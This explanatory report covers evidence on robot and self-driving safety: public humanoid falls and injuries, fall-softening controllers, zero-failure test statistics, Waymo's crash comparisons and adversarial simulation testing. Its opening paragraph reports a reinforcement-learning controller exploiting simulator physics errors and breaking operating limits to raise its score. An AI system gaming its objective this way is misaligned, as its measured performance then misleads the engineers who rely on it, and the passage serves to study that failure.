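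Controllers can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator's physics. When Kordos and colleagues removed the operating limits from training, the resulting controller broke at least one of them in 53% of time steps and used such errors to make progress over difficult simulated terrain. Reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that raises the score, even if it works only in the simulator. Another version, without the terrain map, held one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles and reached less than half the full version's terrain level.

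### Falls and injuries in public

XPeng's humanoid robot, Iron, fell at its first public appearance, in a Shenzhen shopping mall on 31 January 2026. It walked to the centre of the stage, turned to the crowd, raised an arm and toppled forward as staff rushed towards it (Ngo, 2026, *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*). Raising an arm moves the centre of mass, but the shift is small and should be routine to handle. The accounts of the fall give no technical explanation. XPeng's chief executive compared the fall to children learning to walk (TechNode, 2026, *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON falls at debut*).

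Three days later, an elderly spectator and a humanoid collided in a Chengdu mall. Both fell, and the spectator went to hospital. Witnesses in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator had been trying to get out of the robot's way, but the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the accident to a malfunction. The robot's manufacturer is not public, so outsiders can't check which version is right.

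Competitions produce many more falls. Six of the 21 humanoids that started a half-marathon in Beijing in 2025 finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). The next year, more than 100 teams took part and the winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Progress has been rapid, but finishing rates are only a rough guide to falls because a robot may also drop out with an overheated joint or an empty battery.

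At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot tripped over a fallen rival during the 400 metres, regained its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?*). Another robot failed to stop after a practice sprint. It hit a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell, and sparks flew from its hip. Landymore (2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*) could not independently confirm the video but noted that several people had filmed the crash from different angles. In the pendulum model, a robot running at 10 m/s with its centre of mass at 0.9 m has its capture point about 3 m ahead, so it needs many steps to slow down.

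Some of the worst injuries came from robots that stayed upright. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four milk teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the girl's mother said there was no barrier and that the family had not received the robot's operating logs.

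In June 2026 another humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Xinjiang. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and the cause as unknown. A controller can keep a robot balanced and still injure someone if the operator starts a kick while a child is within range.

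The public record of these cases is too thin to support a fall rate for any robot. The cases became known through the press, bystanders' videos or a family's complaint, and the Xiangyang injury took nine months to attract wide attention. None happened in a working factory, where the public wouldn't see a fall and the owner has little reason to publicise it. The record also lacks the number of hours walked. Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) counts 2,056 robots and 1,301 matches at the August games, which could serve as a denominator, but the public accounts of falls are anecdotes.

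### Predicting a fall and softening it

Even robots with good controllers fall, so some researchers try to make the falls less damaging. SafeFall, by Meng and colleagues, adds two networks to a robot's ordinary walking controller. The first, a small network with a memory of recent readings, estimates 50 times a second whether the robot is about to fall. When it predicts a fall, the second takes over the joints and guides the robot to the ground.

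To train the predictor, the team needed examples of states from which a fall was certain. They took simulated runs that ended in a fall and labelled the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last 0.2 seconds as falling. They left out the part in between, where the outcome was unclear. The predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds as falling increased the warning to 0.70 seconds but raised the share of stable states misclassified to 0.16%.

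At 50 judgements a second, an error rate of 0.06% would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if errors were spread evenly. They probably aren't, because the simulated runs involved strong disturbances and ordinary walking is calmer. The team saw no false alarms in push tests on the real G1. The labels record only that one particular walking controller fell, and a better one might have recovered. The team had to retrain the predictor when they switched to another walking controller.

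The protective network learned by reinforcement learning, with penalties for hard contacts and overloaded joints. The penalty for a blow to the head or hands, which contain delicate parts, was 2,000 times that for an equal blow to the torso or thighs. The robot learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body landed first, brace with its elbows and turn its hands away from the floor. Meng and colleagues tested the network in more than 5,000 simulated falls against three alternatives: keeping the walking controller running until impact, holding a standing pose with the arms and legs close to the body, and damping, in which the joints resist movement without holding a posture.

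| Simulated falls | Walking controller | Standing pose | Damping | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak contact force | 4,036 N | 3,132 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
| Average peak joint torque | 613 N·m | 402 N·m | 304 N·m | 132 N·m |
| Contact with head or hands | 99% | 82% | 56% | 0.7% |

The paper's main figures are reductions of 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque relative to the walking controller. Compared with damping, a more sensible fallback, the reductions are 59% and 57% respectively.

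On the real G1, the team measured only impulse, meaning force added up over time, in the hardest 100 milliseconds of a fall. The impulse was 367 newton-seconds with damping and 286 with SafeFall, a 22% reduction. The percentage is more useful than the absolute values, which look too high. An impulse of 286 newton-seconds would change the speed of a 35 kg robot by about 8 m/s, more than a fall from standing height can produce. The real trials show that the protective movements work outside the simulator, but the large reductions in force and torque were measured only in simulation. Meng and colleagues limit their claim to flat or nearly flat ground. The current system cannot handle stairs and ledges, where falls tend to do the most damage.

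### One policy for falling and getting up

Xu and colleagues trained a single policy, FIRM, to keep a robot balanced, control its falls and stand it back up. They extracted a few key poses from each of only five videos of people falling and getting up again. In simulation, the robot learned to move from pose to pose, with penalties for collisions and abrupt changes in force. The team switched off the robot's motors for up to a second at the start of each run so that it began in free fall. They also spliced early parts of a fall onto later parts of a recovery, so that the robot would not respond to every wobble by lying down.

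A single network then learned from 4.5 million examples of these movements. While the robot runs, a second, small network regularly compares the robot's recent motion with a library of stored poses and picks the most suitable pose as the next target.

In simulation, FIRM clearly landed more softly than a limp robot, but its more elaborate parts added little protection. The average peak force inside the joints was 41.2 newtons with the full system and 42.4 newtons with a simple controller that followed the human poses closely. That difference is tiny compared with the variation in results, which was about 18 newtons.

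The benefit was greater for getting up. On uneven simulated ground like that used in training, FIRM succeeded in 93% of attempts, compared with 23% for HoST, an earlier learned controller. FIRM's success rate dropped to 56% on wavy ground, which was not in its training. On a real G1, FIRM stood up in all ten trials on a flat mat and in eight of ten on slippery plastic sheets. Unitree's own fixed routine succeeded in all ten on the mat and seven of ten on the sheets, so these trials can't show that FIRM is better. They also measured only whether the robot got up, not how hard it had landed.

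*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that handles running as well as walking and recovery. The team's G1 humanoid got up from lying on its front and on its back, then walked and ran, but they reported no success rates.

### Harm to people nearby

Training for these systems penalises damage to the robot's joints, cameras and hands, and the tests measure forces on the robot. Neither Meng's nor Xu's team included a person in the simulation or measured the force on someone under the falling robot. A softer landing may also help a bystander, because slower impacts generally hurt less, but that depends on which part of the robot hits the person.

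Protecting the robot can conflict with protecting people nearby. A robot that stretches out its arms to protect its head sweeps a larger area, and one that twists to land on its sturdy torso may twist towards a child. To choose a safer direction, the robot would have to detect people, but both systems use only internal measurements such as tilt and joint angles. Getting up automatically adds another risk if someone has come over to help, as the staff did when Iron fell.

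The danger from a fall also depends on the robot's size. A 35 kg G1, with its centre of mass about 0.7 m above the floor, can release roughly 240 joules in a fall. TOCABI, the 100 kg humanoid described earlier, can release closer to 900 joules, so a result for the G1 is a poor guide to the danger from a larger machine.

For now, distance is the main protection for spectators. Huang Nan, who works in operations at a Chinese amusement park, said in 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) that most venues keep robots on a stage or behind a cordon with an attendant watching. He added that these precautions are entirely voluntary because there is no common standard for such shows.

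## What miles driven and trials survived can show

If a walking robot completes 1,000 test walks without falling, the test puts an upper limit on how often the robot falls. It can't show whether the robot is very reliable or falls too rarely for a fall to appear in 1,000 walks.

### The limit when nothing has failed

Suppose each walk ends in a fall with probability p, and the outcome of one walk has no effect on the others. The chance of n walks without a fall is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

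(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 1,000 walks the limit is 0.3% per walk. A robot that falls on 0.3% of its walks would pass the whole test about one time in 20, and a worse robot would pass less often.

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test does not show that it is. If a company runs 100 such robots for 1,000 walks each, up to 300 falls would be consistent with a test that had none. A single fall during testing raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need nearly 1,600 walks in total to bring it back to 0.3%.

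The formula also assumes that the test walks resemble the walks the robot will take later. If all 1,000 took place on one dry floor, the limit applies only to that floor.

### How far a fleet must drive

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the American research institute RAND, applies the same reasoning to cars, counting miles instead of walks. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

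This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since the uncertainty in a count shrinks only with its square root. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than people takes longer still, because the two rates are so close. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for deaths and for more common events:

| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
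|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a human-level rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's self-driving fleet had covered only 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor, Waymo, now drives about 15 million miles a month, or 275 million in about a year and a half. But it drives those miles on public roads with paying passengers, so the public takes the risk before the evidence is available.

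### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco Bay, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates, leaves out freeways, and counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

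| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human rate. Chance hardly affects the human rate because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. However, an error in how Waymo constructs the human benchmark could shift all three results.

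The reduction varies widely by type of crash. For crashes with a reported injury, Waymo's figures are:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
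| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all US operators of driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

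A car that brakes abruptly could lead other drivers to hit it from behind. Jang checked for this by comparing how often driverless and human-driven cars were stationary when rear-ended. Driverless cars were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so the figures show no sign of a habit of stopping unexpectedly. Some of the driverless cars hit while moving may still have been braking hard.

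Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, its true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so Waymo could easily have had none by chance. In Los Angeles, zero serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles puts the upper limit at 0.04 per million, well below the human rate of 0.15.

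### Journal papers, insurance claims and an outside check

Waymo's own staff published its method in papers in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the same team, extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and again found the largest drop in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The injury estimate has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

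Liability insurance claims are another measure of safety. They seek payment from the party that allegedly caused the harm, so they reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 expected from human drivers, reductions of 88% and 92%, according to Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*. With only two injury claims, the plausible range for the injury reduction is about 72% to 99%, and both of those claims were still open at the time.

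An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found no injury claims, and Waymo describes them as "completely eliminated". Human drivers would have had about four over that distance, at the rate given in the later study. Two claims followed, which shows how little a zero over a short distance guarantees.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers took crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes with the automation off. They kept the 22% of the remaining 736 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared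 with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

IIHS found a crash rate 68% below the human rate overall and 81% below it for injury crashes, the latter close to Waymo's own figure. But its results for individual cities differ considerably from Waymo's. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% above the human one, based on a small sample. Some of the gap is expected because IIHS counted many crashes without injuries and its data end in 2024. The choice of human benchmark may explain some of the rest.

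### Injuries and deaths

Waymo has now driven well over the 161 million miles needed to detect a 20% improvement in injury rates, and its measured improvement is about 80%. A result this large is not due to chance, and IIHS reached nearly the same figure using its own selection of crashes.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether their death rate is lower than the national rate. The US death rate in 2024 was 1.20 per 100 million miles, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, only just below the national rate. A single fatal crash would raise the limit to about 1.75.

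Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category, and at most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. Its death rate could therefore be much lower than that of human drivers or similar to it.

The national rate is only a rough benchmark. It includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. It also counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts each of its cars involved in a crash. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death over the miles of both cars, although two vehicles were in a fatal crash. A benchmark that counted vehicles would be higher, and a fleet could show that it was safer than that benchmark after fewer miles.

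To fill the gap, Waymo cites its own study, which reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids fatal human mistakes such as speeding or running a red light. But the study included only crashes that humans caused, so it can't show whether the software would cause crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

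### Companies that publish no mileage

Nobody can repeat this comparison for Waymo's competitors. The federal reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, reached the same conclusion in December 2025. Federal reports therefore list crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis, but without public mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. A crash rate for Tesla's supervised system would not be a substitute, because it would measure the network together with a human driver who corrects some of its mistakes.

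Chinese robotaxi companies run most of their cars outside the United States, so the federal order doesn't apply to those cars. None of the comparisons described here covers those fleets. To include them, researchers would need a full list of crashes and a human crash rate for the same streets, as well as a large number of miles driven.

Jang partly worked around the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share in which one car turned across another's path was a quarter to a half as large. This method can include every company, but it can't show how often any of them crashes.

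### Whether the human benchmark is fair

Critics say the average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing today's drivers as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Even if excluding impaired and distracted drivers halved the 58 serious crashes expected from humans, Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer.

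Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and crash protection. The insurance study accounted for this by comparing them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

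Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public source gives professional drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used regulators' records to make a limited comparison between self-driving cars and human Uber drivers in San Francisco. It found that self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator, so the study is too early to settle how today's fleet compares with professionals.

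Even a fair benchmark doesn't establish how safe is safe enough. Waymo says its crash comparison doesn't answer that question and points to its internal release process instead.

### Under-reporting and empty cars

Robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury-crash rate to match. If that estimate is too high for these cities, so is the benchmark. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, so any under-reporting there makes human drivers look safer than they are.

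A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, and Jang found that 52% of crashed driverless cars were empty. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 44% of those where the driverless car had a passenger. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in how often a crash injures someone.

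Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. Jang's figures allow a rough check on the injury result too. If all Waymo crashes had injured people as often as those with a passenger aboard, there would have been about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. That is still 72% below the human figure, or 59% below it without the correction for under-reporting.

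### Easier roads

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because the human injury rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix.

Adjusting the human crash rate for where the cars drive can support Waymo's case as well as its critics'. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving fleet in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars moved to busier districts where the expected human rate was over 30% above the county's. A comparison with the county average would have made the fleet look too safe at first and not safe enough later.

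The adjustment doesn't cover the time of day or the weather, because the official mileage data lack that detail. Human drivers crash more per mile late at night, and a taxi service may do more of its driving then than people do, which would bias the comparison against Waymo. But Waymo can keep its cars off flooded streets or suspend service in a storm, while the human average includes people who drove in those conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't measure how safe Waymo's cars are in it.

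### Company data

Waymo chooses the method, supplies the mileage and publishes the result. But the law requires it to report crashes, it releases the files behind its calculations, and it relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious. IIHS made its own selection from the federal crash reports but still had to use Waymo's mileage.

The written descriptions of crashes, which come from the companies, are less trustworthy than the counts because they omit a good deal. Jang found that in 18% of 112 crashes in which an airbag opened, the description mentioned nothing that would make the crash reportable to the police. Jang also had a language model judge from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them.

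Such omissions can happen without dishonesty, but they show why researchers should rely on the structured fields of the federal form. Waymo's headline figures are mostly based on those fields. Scanlon and colleagues accept the wider point and call for independent researchers to have access to the data. IIHS President David Harkey said of driverless cars that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

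### Software that changes as the miles add up

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by a long series of software versions. Waymo defends combining them by saying that safety researchers routinely pool versions of a technology and that recent miles dominate the total. In the four cities Waymo served throughout the period, about 35% of the miles came in the first half of 2026.

Pooled miles show whether the fleet has been safer than human drivers so far, but they are weaker evidence about the version a passenger will ride in tomorrow. At the present pace, a release used for two months covers about 30 million miles. If it causes no serious-injury crashes, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.1 per million miles on its rate of such crashes, about half the human rate. One release can therefore build up respectable evidence on serious injuries, but only by the time its successor is ready. It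 provides almost no evidence on deaths, because average human drivers would cause fewer than one over the same distance.

A new software release can also introduce a fault that doesn't show up in crash rates. Waymo's August 2025 update caused its cars to illegally pass stopped school buses, and the company's injury rate could still have improved while this was happening.

### Walking robots

Public accounts of robot falls don't include hours of operation or distance travelled, and race results mostly record who finished. Laboratory reports do give the number of trials, but it is small. FIRM, the policy that lets a Unitree G1 control its falls and get up again, stood up in all ten trials on a flat mat. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, so the robot might still fail one attempt in four. The trotting controller for the Go2 completed four of five runs over a course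 of platforms and a ramp, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 66%. These experiments can show that a method works on a real machine, but not that a robot is fit to walk among people.

Useful field data would be fairly easy to define. Suppose a warehouse robot works 2,000 hours a year and its owner will accept one fall a year. By the 3/n rule, 6,000 robot-hours without a fall would show with 95% confidence that the fall rate is no higher than that, and 20 robots could complete the test in 300 hours each. The hours would count only if nobody steadied the robots and the floors and loads matched those in the warehouse.

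Researchers would also need to agree on what counts as a fall, since the experiments described earlier used different criteria. Decades of police records allow self-driving cars to be compared with human drivers, but there is no obvious equivalent for walking robots.

### Why a low average does not limit the worst case

Miles and trials measure how often a machine fails on average across the conditions it happened to meet. That average can hide a condition in which it does badly. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched crashes of automated cars, including ones with driver assistance, to crashes of human-driven cars in similar conditions. The automated cars did better in most situations, but crashed about five times as often at dawn or dusk.

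Situations that the machine has not yet encountered are a more serious problem. A car might encounter a particular combination of road layout, light and traffic only once in a billion miles, and its network might drive into another vehicle every time. In 271.3 million miles, a fleet would have about a 76% chance of never encountering that combination, so it would most likely have no such crash on record. If the fleet then grew tenfold, the crash would happen about twice a year.

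A rare fault may hardly matter to an insurer or a city deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries, because it happens too seldom to change the average. But a single failure is enough to make a safety property false. Driving more random miles is also an inefficient way to find such a fault, since those miles mostly repeat ordinary driving. One controller for a four-legged robot passed 1,000 random tests and then fell in conditions those tests had missed.

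## Searching in simulation for the conditions that cause failure

Random tests seldom find rare failures, so engineers also deliberately search for them. In falsification, a program simulates the machine repeatedly and uses each result to choose more dangerous conditions for the next run. When a run breaks the safety property, engineers can replay it to find out what went wrong.

### From a safety rule to a score

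The program needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. If it only records whether there was a crash, it treats a miss by 20 metres the same as a miss by 20 centimetres. The robustness score of signal temporal logic gives the two misses different values, and it is negative when a run breaks the rule.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, describe how to score longer rules. A rule that must hold at every moment in an interval gets the lowest score in that interval, and a rule that must hold at some moment gets the highest. Two rules joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, and two joined by "or" get the higher.

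Suppose a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead, and the program can choose when and how hard the car ahead brakes. The score is the smallest gap during the run, in metres, minus 5. In the first run the smallest gap is 12 metres, so the score is +7. Harder braking lowers the score to +3, so the program tries even harder braking and then varies the timing. When the gap shrinks to 4 metres, the score is −1 and the program has found a counterexample.

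Some programs use an optimizer, which changes the disturbances a little at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score. Others use a second neural network, called an adversary, to choose each disturbance in response to what the machine is doing. They usually train the adversary with reinforcement learning and reward it for making the machine fail.

Simulations can be slow, so Kötz and colleagues first search a faster approximation. Their program fits a neural network to the runs so far, converts it into a formula and calculates which inputs should break the rule. It then tries those inputs on the system itself. If the system passes, the program adds the run to its data and starts again. On standard benchmark problems, this took orders of magnitude fewer runs than methods that don't model the system's motion.

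### Adaptive stress testing

A search that rewards any crash may find absurd ones, such as a pedestrian sprinting at a car. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. Their adversary controlled how the pedestrians accelerated and how wrongly the car measured their positions and speeds. Its reward was:

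- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) for a run that ended without one
- −log(1 + M) for each step along the way

M measures how far the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors depart from the team's model of them. The best total therefore comes from a crash in which they depart from it as little as possible.

In one scenario, the pedestrian had to turn towards the car to be hit. In another, the pedestrian started further from the road and was hit while walking almost straight ahead, because the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb and so reacted too late. Koren and colleagues blamed the car for this crash and suggested that it should watch people beyond the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian in their other two scenarios, so those crashes gave them nothing to fix in the car. The car ran a simple hand-written driving model that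 they knew to be unsafe, so the experiment tested the search method more than the car.

*How Do We Fail?* (2022) applied the same approach to perception. In its simulations of bad weather, false reflections made a neighbouring car that was driving straight appear to turn across the tested car's path. An error like this could make a self-driving car brake unnecessarily.

It is harder to make commercial software fail. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with engineers from Torc Robotics to test the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner chooses paths using ranked rules and numerical optimization, so it is not a clear example of a learned controller, but the search does not require knowing how the planner works. In the test, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while the program added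 errors to the position the truck perceived.

In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. By the 3/n rule, its crash rate in this scenario is therefore below 0.15% with 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing made it crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of the error sequences it has tried. This method produced nine crashes in 300 runs. The truck could have braked in time to avoid five of them, but the other four required harder braking than it was capable of.

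The nine crashes may still be more useful, because the errors behind them were about as probable as those in ordinary random runs. Adaptive stress testing produced error sequences so improbable that, if their calculated probabilities are taken literally, no truck would ever encounter them. The natural logarithm of their probability averaged −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the other method.

But those probabilities come from a model in which each error is independent of the one before. In that model, the chance that 100 readings in a row are all wrong by at least two standard deviations in the same direction is about 1 in 10¹⁶⁴. A badly calibrated sensor could produce such a run every day. Before dismissing a failure as too improbable, engineers should check whether the noise model allows for errors that persist from one reading to the next.

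### Estimating how often a failure would happen

Finding a crash doesn't show how common it would be. Importance sampling estimates this by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for the excess. Let p(x) be the real probability of conditions x, and q(x) the probability with which the program picks them. After N runs, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

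where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it didn't. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

Suppose a robot meets ice on one walk in 10,000, falls on 30% of those walks and never falls otherwise. Its true fall rate is 3 in 100,000, and 1,000 ordinary simulated walks would probably include no ice. If the program puts ice into half of the 1,000 walks, the robot falls about 150 times. Each fall has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 150 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00003, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about six million walks for the same precision.

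*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states the method's one strict condition, that q must be above zero wherever a failure can happen. Suppose the robot also meets wet leaves on one walk in 1,000 and falls on half of those walks, but the program never simulates leaves. The true rate is now 53 in 100,000, but the estimate is still 3, and the results don't reveal the mistake. The estimate also depends on p. If ice is ten times as common as the engineers assumed, it causes ten times as many falls as they estimated.

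In practice, engineers don't know the dangerous conditions beforehand, so adaptive versions learn q from earlier runs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used one to test a complete driving system with learned perception and control. On a simulated highway, it was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary sampling. That gain is much smaller than in the ice example, where the dangerous conditions were known in advance. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) later used the approach to evaluate OpenPilot, a commercial system from Comma AI, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

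A related technique, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare crash in stages. If the gap to another car drops below 10 metres in a tenth of runs, below 5 metres in a tenth of those, and to zero in a tenth of those, the crash probability is one in 1,000. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in the industry, said they already use such techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables.

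### The four-legged robot that random pushes could not topple

The robot that passed 1,000 random tests was a simulated ANYmal with the simple blind policy described earlier. Shi and colleagues had it walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s and pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They ran four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but an adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

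The adversary was a small network that received the same measurements as the walking policy. In training, it lost points for every step the robot stayed up and gained points when the robot tilted, shook or overloaded its motors. Such an adversary tends to jump between full force in opposite directions, which real disturbances rarely do, so the team added a penalty that made its output smoother.

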